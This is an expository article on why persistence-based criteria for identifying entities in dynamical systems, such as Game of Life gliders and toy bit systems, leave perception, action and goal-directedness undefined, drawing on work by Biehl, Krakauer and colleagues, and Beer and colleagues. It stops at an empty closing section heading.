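# Why persistence-based entity criteria leave perception, action and goals undefined

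## What a persistence criterion identifies

A persistence criterion identifies entities in a dynamical system by how they hold together or maintain themselves over time. Several such criteria come from artificial life, the field that studies living organisation through simulations and synthetic models. Others come from theoretical biologists who want to find organisms without first looking for cell membranes or genes. Much of this work also aims to define an agent in a way that applies to any world with fixed laws. Most definitions treat an agent as an entity that also perceives, acts and pursues goals. A persistence criterion identifies entities but does not define perception, action or goals.

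### Systems, trajectories and patterns

The usual test case is the Game of Life, which John Conway devised in 1970. It consists of a grid of square cells, each live or dead. At every step, a live cell stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and otherwise dies. A dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its neighbours are live. The *system* is the whole world under study, which here is the grid together with this rule. A *trajectory* is one complete history of the grid, covering every cell at every step. Conway's rule is deterministic, so the starting position determines the whole trajectory. Other systems have random rules, which give each trajectory a probability.

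Some arrangements of cells recreate themselves as the rule runs. The best known is the glider, five live cells that reappear one cell further along the diagonal every four steps:

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
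```

By step 4 only one of the original five cells is still live, and by step 8 none is, but people still speak of one glider. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) makes this exact using *patterns*. A pattern fixes the values of some of the system's variables at some times and leaves the rest open. The glider's cells along its whole path form a pattern, and so does a single dead cell at step 12. At any step, everything in the grid outside the glider is its *environment*.

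Biehl argues that entities should be patterns rather than sets of cells, because a definition of entities must not rule out anything that known agents or life-like structures do. A glider has many parts, changes the cells it occupies, and appears in some trajectories but not others. A list of cells and times can represent the first two properties but not the third, because those cells exist in every trajectory, with or without a glider. The same objection applies to the perception-action loop, the common model in which agent and environment are two fixed processes joined by sensor values and actions, because the agent is present by construction in every history of the world.

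Even half a glider together with half of a motionless block on the far side of the grid counts as a pattern, though hardly anyone would call it a thing. Biehl uses the term *entity-set* for the patterns one decides to count as entities, and a persistence criterion is one way to decide.

### From entity to agent

Biehl's working definition of an agent is a distinguished entity, contained in a strictly larger system, that exhibits perception, action and goal-directedness. "Strictly larger" means that the system contains something besides the entity at every time the entity exists. Since every agent is an entity, a set of entities that omits an agent is wrong. Biehl notes that the goal requirement is weak because any goal counts for any agent, whereas stricter authors require goals that are in the agent's own interest, such as survival.

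The definition reworks an older one from *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009). That paper reviews definitions from robotics, AI and biology, finds that most rely on undefined words such as "sensing", "action" and "goal", and identifies three requirements for agency.

The first is individuality, which means that the system must distinguish itself from its surroundings without relying on an observer. A table, a pen and a lamp make up a "workplace" only for the person who works there. If an agent's identity depended on an observer in this way, the observer's identity would need another observer, and so on without end.

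Interactional asymmetry, the second, means that the system is the active source of what passes between it and its environment. Barandiaran and colleagues tried two obvious readings of "source" and rejected both. Energy will not do, since a bird gliding on the wind spends very little and still acts. Nor will statistical influence: a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it move through the air in nearly the same way. They settled on something weaker. The states of agent and environment, S and E, affect each other symmetrically under a set of conditions Q, and now and then the agent changes one of those conditions, p, according to its own state:

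Δp = H(S), during some limited interval T

The diver's leg muscles do this when they turn standing on rock into free fall.

Normativity, the last requirement, is that the agent changes the conditions in relation to a standard of its own, by which it can succeed or fail. A planet cannot fail to follow the law of gravity. Barandiaran and colleagues use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably here, as does Biehl. They apply the requirements to five cases:

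| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | no |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bacterium swimming towards food under the control of its metabolism | yes | yes | yes | yes |

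The verdicts apply to the interaction, not the creature, so a kitten that crawls to its mother would presumably get a different one. Four of the five cases meet the individuality condition, but only one is a case of agency. Barandiaran and colleagues nonetheless call individuality a precondition of the other two conditions, because an action or a norm has to belong to something.

The two lists do not match exactly. The older one has no separate entry for perception. Biehl adds it because so many other authors require it, and takes the word "interactional" as a sign that Barandiaran and colleagues would agree. Individuality is also a stronger condition than Biehl's "distinguished entity", because the system must draw its own boundary, whereas an analyst chooses and applies a formal criterion.

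### Information carried forward

*The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger et al., 2020) proposes that individuals are aggregates that carry information from their past into their future. Applying this idea requires measurements of many variables over time and a proposed division of those variables into a candidate entity and its environment. The result is a few scores, in bits, for that division.

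Let Sₙ be the state of the candidate entity at step n and Eₙ the state of its environment. (Krakauer and colleagues call the candidate "the system", a word that here means the whole world.) The mutual information I(X; Y) is the amount by which knowing Y reduces one's uncertainty about X, and a vertical bar marks what one knows already. The three basic measures are:

- organismal individuality, A∗ = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ)
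- colonial individuality, A = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ)
- environmentally determined individuality, nC = I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ)

A∗ and A come from two ways of splitting the same quantity, the information that the present states of the entity and its environment give about the entity's next state. This quantity, I(Sₙ, Eₙ; Sₙ₊₁), equals both A∗ + nC and A + I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ). The splits differ in how they assign regularities that could be predicted from either the entity or the environment alone. The first attributes them to the entity, as part of A∗, and the second to the environment, as part of I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ).

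A finer decomposition separates information that only the entity holds, information that only the environment holds, shared information (SI), which either one provides, and complementary information (CI), which appears only when one looks at both together. A∗ is then the shared part plus the entity's unique part, and A is the complementary part plus that same unique part. A fourth measure, environmental coding, is

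NTIC = SI(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ, Eₙ) − CI(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ, Eₙ)

Krakauer and colleagues interpret a large value as nature dominating nurture, meaning that the entity has information about the environment built in and does not need to acquire it. Specialists still disagree about how to calculate the separate parts. This disagreement does not affect NTIC, because the unique part cancels and NTIC equals A∗ − A.

Some one-bit cases show how the measures behave. Suppose that entity and environment are one bit each, and that each bit starts as a fair coin toss. The formulas then give:

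| Next value of the entity's bit | Environment's bit | A∗ | A | nC | NTIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same as its present value | random at every step | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| the environment's present value | random at every step | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| the environment's present value | never changes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 if the two bits agree, otherwise 0 | random at every step | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

(The third row describes the situation after the first step, once the two bits match.) The rows are extreme versions of an example in which Krakauer and colleagues vary how strongly the entity is coupled to its own past, to the environment, and to the combination of both. They find the same tendencies. When the environment has a memory and the entity depends strongly on it, A∗ is high while A and nC are low. When the combined coupling dominates, organismal individuality fades and colonial individuality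 appears. A∗ is 1 bit in both the first and third rows, although the bit preserves itself in one and a constant environment holds it in place in the other, so A is needed to distinguish them.

Krakauer and colleagues hope this criterion will apply widely. It makes individuality a matter of degree, and it allows individuals to exist at any level from molecules to cultures and to contain other individuals. It requires neither replication nor a membrane, so an ant colony or a virus can qualify. They imagine visitors to another planet using it to find individuals without knowing what sort of life to expect.

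Krakauer and colleagues do not claim to locate an individual's exact boundary, and A∗ and A cannot do so. Moving a variable from the environment into the entity never lowers either measure, so an unconstrained search for the highest score could continue until the entity included the whole system. The measure nC can rise or fall, because it loses the influence that has become internal and gains whatever influence the absorbed variable receives from the remaining environment. Krakauer and colleagues say that getting a sharp boundary would require adding a penalty for size. They offer the measures as different "windows" on individuality and leave the search algorithm to later work.

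### Parts that make each other more probable

Biehl's criterion, complete local integration, uses the probabilities of all of a system's trajectories to score every pattern in the system, without starting from a proposed cut. The patterns with positive scores are the entities.

The score is based on the idea that every part of an entity should make every other part more probable. Arms rarely occur without bodies, so an arm makes a body much more likely, and vice versa. A monkey's leg barely raises the probability of a piece of tree trunk. The parts can be separated in space or time, so a living thing at noon also raises the probability of a living thing nearby a minute later.

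To score a pattern x, cut it into two or more parts. Divide the probability of x by the product of the probabilities of the parts, which is the probability x would have if the parts were independent. Take the logarithm. Then do the same for every other way of cutting x up, and keep the lowest result:

ι(x) = minimum, over all partitions of x into two or more parts, of log₂ [ p(x) / product of p(part) ]

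Because the minimum counts, one cut that reveals independent parts is enough to disqualify a pattern.

Biehl's simplest example has two bits that never change and never affect each other, followed for three steps. Each starts as 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. The pattern "the first bit is 0 at all three steps" has probability 1/2, because the starting value fixes the others, and any part of the pattern has probability 1/2 for the same reason. Cutting it into two parts gives log₂ [(1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2)] = 1, and cutting it into three gives log₂ [(1/2) / (1/8)] = 2. The score is the lowest of these values, 1 bit, so the unchanging bit is an entity. If the pattern also includes the second bit, its probability falls to 1/4. The cut between the two bits then gives log₂ [(1/4) / (1/2 × 1/2)] = 0, so the combination is not an entity, as it should be for two unrelated bits.

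For an unchanging bit, a cut into k parts always gives k − 1, so the minimum is 1 whether the bit lasts for three steps or three million. The score measures how tightly the parts imply one another, and longer survival does not raise it. The score is also closely linked to the previous criterion. A pattern that fixes one variable at two successive steps allows only one cut, and its average score over all the values the variable might take is exactly A∗. Biehl scores what happened in one particular history, whereas Krakauer and colleagues average over everything that could happen.

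Each trajectory contains eight entities, four per bit. For each bit, these are the full three-step pattern and each pair of steps. One pair consists of the first and third steps, so the entity disappears at the second step and then returns. Biehl calls such cases counterintuitive and leaves open whether they arise only because the example is so small. In a second version with noise, the two bits together keep their values with probability 0.97 at each step and jump to each of the three other combinations with probability 0.01. The unchanging bit now scores about 0.97. There are also new entities that spread over both bits or shift from one bit to the other, as a glider shifts from cell to cell, but in the trajectory where nothing changes, their scores are more than ten times lower.

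Nobody could do this calculation directly for a glider. Six variables already allow 203 partitions. A seven-by-seven Game of Life grid followed for three steps has 147 variables, which can take 2¹⁴⁷ combinations of values, and the number of partitions grows even faster as variables are added. The thesis computes entities only for the two six-variable systems, so the claim that complete local integration would pick out gliders and organisms rests on the intuition about arms and bodies.

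Biehl presents the criterion as tentative, one candidate among several. Its advantage is that it scores whole histories. Methods that look for structures one time step at a time must then match them between steps, and they tend to fail when two gliders collide. Biehl acknowledges that the criterion is broad enough to include soap bubbles, because half a bubble lasts a split second while a whole one can last for minutes, and uses them to illustrate that not every entity is an agent. The thesis then defines action and perception separately, for any entity-set, but for goal-directedness Biehl writes, "we make no proposal".

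### Closed networks of processes

The oldest of these ideas, autopoiesis, does not use probabilities. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela used the term to describe a living thing as a network of processes that keeps producing itself and its own boundary. *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, 2024) applies the idea to the glider.

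Beer and colleagues treat Conway's rule as a kind of physics that gives rise to a kind of chemistry. A process takes a three-by-three block of cells and yields the next value of the middle cell. It may switch that cell on (production), switch it off (destruction), keep it on or keep it off. The resulting cell helps to trigger other processes at the next step, and the first process is linked to each of these. For a lone glider in an empty grid, the links eventually lead back to where they began. The network is closed, meaning that its processes keep bringing one another about.

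When a glider is not alone on the grid, the cells along its edge have neighbours whose values depend on the surroundings. Beer and colleagues handle these cells with partial processes, in which some of the nine cells are unknown. For instance, a dead edge cell may stay dead or come alive depending on how many of the unknown neighbours are live. With all such alternatives included, the glider's network has 352 processes and 5,912 links. Of these processes, 32 receive links but send none, so they are not part of the closure. Beer and colleagues describe them as waste that the glider sheds as it moves. The remaining 320 processes make up the closed network.

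The analyst supplies the system's rule and a structure to trace, and obtains a network and a verdict on what belongs to it. Membership is not scored by degree; a process is either part of the closure or not. The geometry does not have to be supplied separately, because an algorithm can rebuild the glider's layout from the links alone. It arrives at sixteen configurations, which are the glider's two shapes in four orientations and two mirror images.

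Beer and colleagues claim that closure determines from within where an entity's existence ends. Modellers usually set that limit by hand, for example by declaring a simulated cell dead once some chemical falls below a chosen level. Beer and colleagues instead use the closed network to work out which surroundings a glider can withstand, and from these they derive its viability region, the set of all configurations in which the glider exists. They believe this is the first such derivation for any entity of this kind.

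The procedure starts from a structure that someone has already noticed, which is a limitation for a criterion meant to find entities. Biehl made a related complaint that Beer's earlier work on the glider gave no general rule for which structures count, in particular when closure breaks down briefly or one closed structure turns into another. The 2024 derivation settles the first case by stipulation, counting any disruption of the network as the end of the glider. Beer and colleagues acknowledge that one could equally well say that a glider survives if it re-forms at once, which would change the boundary of the viability region. To that extent, when a glider has ceased to exist still depends on the observer, although Barandiaran and colleagues wanted to keep the observer out of individuality.

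## Why the same persistence score fits different kinds of sensing, acting and goals

Even a criterion that picked out the right entities in every system would give us only a set of patterns, or a score for each candidate. To describe one of these entities as an agent, we would also need a map from environments to percepts, which groups states of the surroundings by how they affect the entity. We would need a set of alternatives that the entity could have chosen instead, and a ranking of outcomes that lets us count what it did as a success or a failure. A score contains none of these, and entities with the same score can differ in all three.

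### Four systems with the same score

The following example is this reference's own. The entity consists of two bits, m1 and m2, and the environment is a single bit, E. All three start as independent fair coin tosses, and m1 never changes. Four versions of the system differ in what happens to the other two bits at each step:

- System A: m2 and E are both fresh coin tosses.
- System B: m2 is a fresh coin toss, and E copies the old m2.
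- System C: m2 copies the old E, and E is a fresh coin toss.
- System D: m2 and E swap values.

Organismal individuality, the first measure of Krakauer and colleagues, is the information that the entity's present state gives about its next state. The next state has two bits of uncertainty. Knowing the present state removes one of them, because m1 stays the same. It does not help predict the next m2, which is a fresh coin toss in A and B and comes from the independent bit E in C and D. The score is therefore 1 bit in all four systems.

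Colonial individuality takes E as known beforehand. In A and B this makes no difference, so the score is still 1 bit. In C and D, E already determines the next m2. Only m1 remains uncertain, and the entity's present state determines it, so the score is again 1 bit. All four systems turn independent fair bits into independent fair bits, so these scores hold at every step.

To find out what influences what, flip a single bit by hand and see whether anything changes on the other side of the boundary one step later:

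| System | Score, E unknown | Score, E known | Flipping E changes the entity | Flipping m2 changes the environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 1 bit | no | no |
| B | 1 bit | 1 bit | no | yes |
| C | 1 bit | 1 bit | yes | no |
| D | 1 bit | 1 bit | yes | yes |

System A has no coupling, B has only outgoing influence, C has only incoming influence, and D has both. The score is the same in B, where the entity sets the environment's next value, as in A, where it has no effect on the environment. So even if organismal individuality should be high when an entity largely controls its environment, as Krakauer and colleagues write, one cannot infer control from a high score.

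The two bits of (m1, m2) have nothing to do with each other, so Biehl's complete local integration would reject the pair as an entity. Replacing m1 with a bit *a* that is 1 when m1 and m2 differ and 0 when they match fixes this. The entity now consists of *a* and m2, and it preserves whether these two bits agree, which cannot be read from either bit alone. A pattern that fixes both bits at two successive steps has probability 1/8 if it can occur at all, while any smaller part of it with k bits has probability 1/2ᵏ. Every possible cut then gives log₂ [(1/8) / (1/16)] = 1 bit. The pattern counts as an entity, with the same score, in all four systems.

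The choice of time scale matters more. Over two steps, D's score rises to 2 bits, because the old value of m2 passes into the environment and comes back. Over three steps, it is 1 bit again. Krakauer and colleagues call the time scale critical, since the regularities they measure may not show up over very short or very long periods. But A, B and C score 1 bit over any number of steps, so a longer interval can at most distinguish D from the other three.

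### Measures that include the environment

Some measures take the environment into account. Krakauer and colleagues start from the information that entity and environment together give about the entity's next state. This is 1 bit in A and B and 2 bits in C and D. The extra bit comes from the environment's influence on the entity, so the measure detects that influence, but it doesn't distinguish A from B or C from D.

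A and B have identical probabilities for the entity's present state, the environment's present state and the entity's next state, and differ only in what the environment does next. Any score computed only from those probabilities is therefore the same for both. *Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition* (2025) criticises the individuality theory for failing to calculate the parts of the information that describe an entity's flexible response to its environment. A better calculation would improve the account of incoming influence, but it would still not distinguish A from B.

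These measures can miss even the environment's influence on the entity. Krakauer and colleagues call an entity informationally closed when the environment adds nothing to what the entity's own state already predicts about its future. They point out that a closed entity can still depend causally on its environment, as a bit does when it copies a constant environment.

Swapping the entity and the environment in the same formula measures the missing direction. It gives the information that the entity's present state adds about the environment's next state when the environment's present state is already known. This value is 0 bits in A and C and 1 bit in B and D. Together with the incoming measure, it distinguishes all four systems. But calculating it requires measuring the system's coupling, which the persistence score does not provide.

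LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) made such measurements on a larger scale in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*. They used elementary cellular automata, which are rows of two-state cells that update according to their own value and those of their two neighbours. Ten cells followed one rule and served as the entity, and the 200 cells around them followed another. They flipped single cells and recorded how far the change spread outward, how far it spread inward, and how much of it remained inside when they kept the environment evolving as it would have without the flip. This last measure, retention, is the closest of the three to a persistence score. Retention would be the same in all four toy systems, while the other two measures would differ.

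Experiments by LuValle and colleagues also produced retention without coupling, and coupling without retention. Under rule 204, every cell keeps its value, so the entity retains a flipped bit but transmits nothing. Rule 170 shifts the whole row, so the change crosses the boundary and does not last inside. In a random sample of 2,000 ordered pairs of rules, outward influence was stronger in 725 and inward influence in 900. The remaining 375 scored zero on a measure that multiplies coupling by retention. The researchers warn against reading retention as self-maintenance, because a mechanism that repairs damage would erase the flipped bit and score low.

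### What the full dynamics settle

Anyone who knows the rules of the four systems can easily tell them apart. In the model of Krakauer and colleagues, one rule gives the probabilities of the entity's next state and another gives those of the environment's, and both rules depend on the present states of the entity and the environment. The entity's rule determines the incoming influence, and the environment's rule determines the outgoing influence. The underdetermination comes from reducing these rules to a score. It doesn't suggest that a definition based on the dynamics together with an entity couldn't cover sensing and acting.

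The dynamics here must include what would happen in states that never occur. Krakauer and colleagues note that one can recover both rules from the probabilities of the whole process, but only for combinations of states that have some probability of occurring. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, proves how much information about the rules can be lost otherwise. A row of cells that each hold two bits could follow either of two alternative rules. Under the first, nothing ever changes. Under the second, each cell keeps its first bit and passes its second bit to the right. If every second bit starts at 0 and the first bits contain the same string at two separate places, both rules produce the same unchanging history. But if one alters the second bits of the left-hand copy, the change eventually reaches the right-hand copy only under the second rule. A criterion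 that uses only the history must therefore give both systems the same verdict, and so must one that uses the probabilities of all histories if the second bits are certain to start at 0.

A record of which changes make a difference where would not be enough either, because it does not show how much of each change gets through. Doubrovinski constructs a second pair of systems with identical histories and identical records of this kind. In one system, a moving pattern carries any alteration forward intact. In the other, the rule reduces the alteration to a single bit per cell.

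Describing the dynamics also requires a choice of variables. In system D, one could describe the environment by a bit *u* that is 1 when m2 and E differ and 0 when they match. Swapping m2 and E does not change *u*. The next m2 depends on the present m2 and on *u*, but nothing in the entity affects *u*. Under this description, the same system has incoming influence but no outgoing influence. One could reasonably reject *u* because it mixes part of the entity into the environment, but that decision does not follow from the transition rule. Doubrovinski shows that the paper's measures are preserved, up to a constant, under any computable relabelling of individual cells and their values. The paper adds that no notion of this kind could survive arbitrary recodings of the whole system, because these do not preserve any division into parts. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) reaches the related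 conclusion that, in some cases, one plausible choice of causal variables reveals an agent and another reveals none.

The variables and the rule do not determine which influences count as sensing and which as acting. Biehl's definition of action is deliberately weak. It requires only that the environment does not determine what the entity does next, so the entity need not affect the environment. By this definition the entity acts in all four systems, even in A, because E never determines the next value of m1. Under a stricter definition that also required an effect on the environment, the entity would act only in B and D. Whether the entity acts in A and C therefore depends on the definition, even though what happens in those systems is the same either way.

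Organisational closure, the criterion that Beer and colleagues apply to the glider, is a partial exception to the argument about scores. Knowing only that a network is closed tells us little about coupling, but the network's partial processes show how the glider's edge cells depend on the cells around them. This dependence is part of the transition rule, and one can derive incoming influence from it.

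### Two goals for one system

Goals differ in that even the whole transition rule does not determine them, because it specifies which state comes next but does not rank states. Suppose we apply two rankings to system D: Up ranks a 1 in the environment at the next step above a 0, and Down ranks 0 above 1. When m2 is 1, the entity puts a 1 into the environment, which is a success under Up and a failure under Down, and the reverse holds when m2 is 0. The transition rule, trajectories, scores and directions of influence are the same under both rankings.

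The problem would remain even if an entity always left its environment at 1, rather than satisfying each ranking only half the time as D does. Choosing Up as the better description would assume that what regularly happens is what the entity is trying to bring about. On that assumption, no entity could regularly fail, whereas Barandiaran and colleagues required of a norm that the agent can fail to meet it.

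LuValle and colleagues describe a regular failure of this sort. A random bit, the challenge, passes through a sensor, an internal channel and an actuator, each of which makes occasional errors. The task is to output a response that matches the challenge. One controller passes the internal bit on to the actuator, and the other inverts it first. Inverting a bit loses no information, so the two controllers have identical scores at all three stages. With error rates of 10%, 5% and 10% respectively, both score 0.531 bits at the sensor and the actuator and 0.714 bits in the internal channel, but the first controller succeeds 78.8% of the time and the second 21.2%.

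Unlike the two versions of D, these controllers have different mechanisms, so the full dynamics distinguish them but do not show which one is the failure. If the task were to produce the opposite of the challenge, the two success rates would swap. LuValle and colleagues conclude that the missing element is a requirement, which someone must specify independently of the information measures.

Although a given amount of sensing and acting does not imply any particular goal, a given goal does place demands on sensing and acting. If the challenge is a fair coin toss and can reach the response by no other route, a controller that errs with probability ε, below one half, needs at least 1 − h(ε) bits at every link, where h(ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. For the better controller above, this minimum is about a quarter of a bit.

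*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) holds that any notion of goal-directedness involves what an agent would have done differently to achieve its goal if its circumstances had been different. The full dynamics supply counterfactual facts. In D, for example, the environment would have received a 0 if m2 had been 0 instead of 1. But we can't say that this would have been a way of achieving the goal unless we already have the ranking.

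*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because such measurements only indicate how well a formal model fits a system. The example of D supports a weaker conclusion, that the transition rule alone does not determine a ranking. Some further fact about an entity, such as how it maintains itself, might still favour one ranking over another. Survival is the usual candidate for the goal, but choosing it requires an argument that none of the scores provides.

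### Finding an entity and finding an agent

Most entity criteria are not presented as definitions of agents. Biehl reviews several criteria and methods, including filters that highlight gliders in cellular automata, a method that groups cells and moments into larger units, and a measure of how complex a pattern is. Biehl notes that none of these is intended to define perception, action or goal-directedness. Integrated information theory, a mathematical theory of consciousness, comes closer because it mentions entities with "ports-in" and "ports-out", but Biehl knows of no formal definition of those ports. The main exception in the review is the neuroscientist Karl Friston's 2013 account of living things as Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables whose values, once known, make an entity's inside and outside statistically independent. Friston's account includes perception, action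 and a kind of goal-directedness, but Biehl says that how to evaluate these claims is an open research question.

Krakauer and colleagues say they avoided discussing the specific functional or selective benefits of the levels they identify, and they provide no mechanism that would generate a suitable history. They also suspect that biological individuals need error-correcting mechanisms, which monitor internal states and keep deviations small, and that this need helps to distinguish biological phenomena from purely physical ones. Their scores do not test for such mechanisms, and a bit that nothing ever disturbs gets the maximum score.

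Researchers who start from agency tend to leave the opposite gap. *When is an action caused from within?* (2019) traces the causes of actions in simulated creatures whose parts were specified in advance. It acknowledges that a more fundamental account of agency would also need a way to determine which elements make up the agent, so it proposes a two-part definition. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) deals with how actions begin within a system and explicitly leaves aside how the system determines its own boundary. According to *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, anyone who attributes agency has to settle four things: the boundary, the variables that show whether the system is the source of its actions, a principle for deciding whether it is pursuing a goal, and which changes in its behaviour count as adaptation. A persistence criterion offers an answer to the first.

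In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) argue that persistence is "too permissive" to be sufficient for agency. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour, but the norms that govern their persistence have different origins. A thermostat's norm, for example, comes from its user. Their theory separates autonomy, in which a system regenerates the constraints that keep it going, from goal-directedness, and both from agency. They hold that an agent also adjusts how it interacts with its environment in anticipation of possible futures. *The Physics of Life* (2025) makes the narrower point that a hurricane may keep itself in a stable state without having any information about its surroundings that it needs to survive.

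Researchers disagree about whether these additional conditions are objective. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that if agency depends on a frame of reference, it belongs to the observer's perspective and not to the system. They also consider behaviour alone unreliable evidence, since the best poker player at the table may lose to bad luck. They look instead at how a system processes its inputs, and propose that an agent must at least be able to change how it responds as a result of its earlier outputs. All four toy systems, including D, would fail this test because their rules never change.

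Kagan and colleagues present the test as necessary but not sufficient, and one of their examples shows why passing it does not establish whether a system has goals. In this example, a simulated electronic component adjusts its own sensitivity and baseline using slow averages of its recent activity. Its equations contain target values for the average level and variability of its internal state. The researchers chose those values when they wrote the model, and the component would behave the same way if they had called them constants instead of targets.

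## Deriving actions from an entity's possible futures

Philosophers often distinguish actions from other events by saying that someone makes an action happen, whereas other events merely happen to people. This distinction is hard to make sense of in a system with a fixed rule, because the rule settles what comes next everywhere, or at least how probable it is, and leaves nothing for an entity to add. Patterns that extend over time create a further difficulty. A glider's pattern includes its cells at every step of its path, so it includes the results of whatever the glider did. A pattern with different results would be a different entity.

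In *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, Biehl and Polani (2017) respond by comparing an entity with others in the same entity-set that could have been in its place.

### What no observer could predict

The comparison starts from the remark that people tend to use the word "action" for events that come from a bounded part of the world whose workings they cannot see or do not understand. Biehl's example is lightning, which people once explained as the act of a god and now explain by electricity. Biehl suspects that if we could follow every detail of a working brain, its behaviour would look like an apple falling to the ground.

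On this view, what counts as an action would vary with the observer's knowledge. Biehl and Polani avoid this by looking for events that no observer inside the system could predict. Any such observer is part of the entity's environment. Suppose the environment is in the same state in two possible trajectories, but the entity continues differently in each. No observer in the environment can then predict which continuation will follow. An observer that could distinguish the two cases earlier must have forgotten the difference, because its state is now the same in both. Biehl and Polani therefore don't need to specify what an observer is in their definition.

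### The conditions for an action

Let x be an entity that exists at both t and t+1 in some possible trajectory. It performs an action at t if there is an entity y such that:

1. y occurs in a different trajectory that also has a probability above zero;
2. at t, y occupies the same variables as x;
3. at t, all the other variables have the same values in both trajectories;
4. at t+1, x and y differ.

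The action is x's configuration at t+1. Biehl and Polani call y's configuration at t+1 the *co-action* and y the co-action entity. The conditions are symmetric, so if x acts, y acts too.

Condition 1 excludes alternatives that the rule forbids and makes action depend on which starting states are possible. If a deterministic system can start in only one way, it has only one trajectory, so nothing in it acts. Conditions 2 and 3 ensure that both entities face the same environment. Requiring the environments to match over several earlier steps as well would make condition 3 stricter. Condition 4 concerns only the entity itself.

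None of the conditions requires x and y to have the same past, or even the same values at t, so the definition does not describe an entity choosing between two courses. Suppose that any starting position of the Game of Life is possible, and that a glider entity includes all nine cells of its three-by-three block. A glider in an otherwise empty grid is heading down and to the right. Rotated by half a turn, it would occupy the same block but head up and to the left. One step later, the two gliders would occupy different blocks, so each would have acted. A glider in an empty grid cannot turn round, but the definition only requires that a different glider could have been in its place.

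These gliders perform *extent actions*, because they occupy different cells at t+1. If two entities occupy the same variables at t+1 and differ only in the values of those variables, they perform *value actions*. A model that treats the agent as a fixed process allows only value actions, whereas a pattern can also move, grow or shrink. Biehl and Polani leave open whether an agent benefits from being able to act in both ways. According to Biehl, a value action can leave the rest of the system, including its whole future, as it would have been after the co-action. An extent action always changes at least which variables belong to the entity.

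### Actions in the perception-action loop

For the perception-action loop, Biehl and Polani take the entity-set to be all the sequences of states that the agent process could go through. Condition 2 then always holds. For an action at t, there must be some environment state after which the agent could be in either of two states. Let Mₜ and Eₜ be the states of agent and environment. The remaining uncertainty about the agent's next state when the present environment is known is

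H(Mₜ₊₁ | Eₜ) = −Σₑ p(e) Σₘ p(m | e) log₂ p(m | e)

where e runs over the possible environments and m over the agent's possible next states. The inner sum is zero if only one next state can follow e. If two or more can, it makes a positive contribution. So H(Mₜ₊₁ | Eₜ) is above zero exactly when the agent can act at t. With n possible next states it can reach at most log₂ n bits, but any positive amount is enough. If one next state has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, the uncertainty is only 0.08 bits, and both still count as actions.

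Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, had already used this quantity to measure *non-heteronomy*, which means that the environment's history does not determine what the system does. Non-heteronomy is only part of their measure of autonomy. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, writes out the whole measure, which for one step of history is

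A = H(Mₜ₊₁ | Eₜ) − H(Mₜ₊₁ | Mₜ, Eₜ)

The second term is the uncertainty that remains when the agent's present state is also known, so subtracting it removes pure noise. The result equals the colonial individuality of Krakauer and colleagues.

Some one-bit cases show how these measures relate to action. Each bit starts as a fair coin toss, and the last row describes the situation after the first step:

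| Entity's bit | Environment's bit | Non-heteronomy | Autonomy | Does the entity act? | Does it affect the environment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keeps its value | random at every step | 1 | 1 | yes | no |
| random at every step | random at every step | 1 | 0 | yes | no |
| copies the environment | random at every step | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| keeps its value | copies the entity | 0 | 0 | no | yes |

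The definition does not distinguish a bit that determines its own next state from one that noise resets at every step. Biehl acknowledges that the definition does not ensure self-determination, and relies on the entity-set to exclude entities made of unrelated random events. The entity-set of the perception-action loop is too permissive to exclude them.

In a deterministic system the subtracted term is zero, as Albantakis notes, so non-heteronomy and autonomy are equal. A deterministic agent in a perception-action loop therefore acts exactly when its colonial individuality is above zero, which means the definition of action adds nothing to the persistence score.

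The last row is the most awkward case, because the entity does not act precisely because it controls its environment completely. The environment holds a copy of the entity's bit, so two trajectories with the same environment must also contain the same entity. This result fits the idea that actions are unpredictable from outside, since an observer with the copy can predict the bit perfectly, but it conflicts with the ordinary idea that agents act on their surroundings.

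Bertschinger and colleagues saw the corresponding problem for autonomy. Their measure works well if the system cannot influence its environment. If the system has full control, they recommend ignoring the environment's history and using the information between the system's successive states, which is 1 bit in the last row. When influence runs both ways, it is unclear whether the system or the environment caused the observed correlations. They define a causal version of the measure that resolves this ambiguity if the interaction structure is known. Even then, they cannot attribute an effect to either one alone if it depends on both in combination.

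The perception-action loop already had its own notion of action, based on effects on the environment. Two agent states belong to the same group if they have the same influence on the environment's next state, and each group is one action. In the first row of the table, both values of the entity's bit fall into a single group, because the bit's value makes no difference to the environment. In the last row they form two groups. The loop's notion and the 2017 definition therefore give opposite results for both rows. Biehl and Polani extend the loop's notion of perception to patterns, but they replace its notion of action with one based on the entity's own next state. Biehl mentions the option of also requiring a difference in the environment, but leaves it for later work.

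### Random events that count as actions

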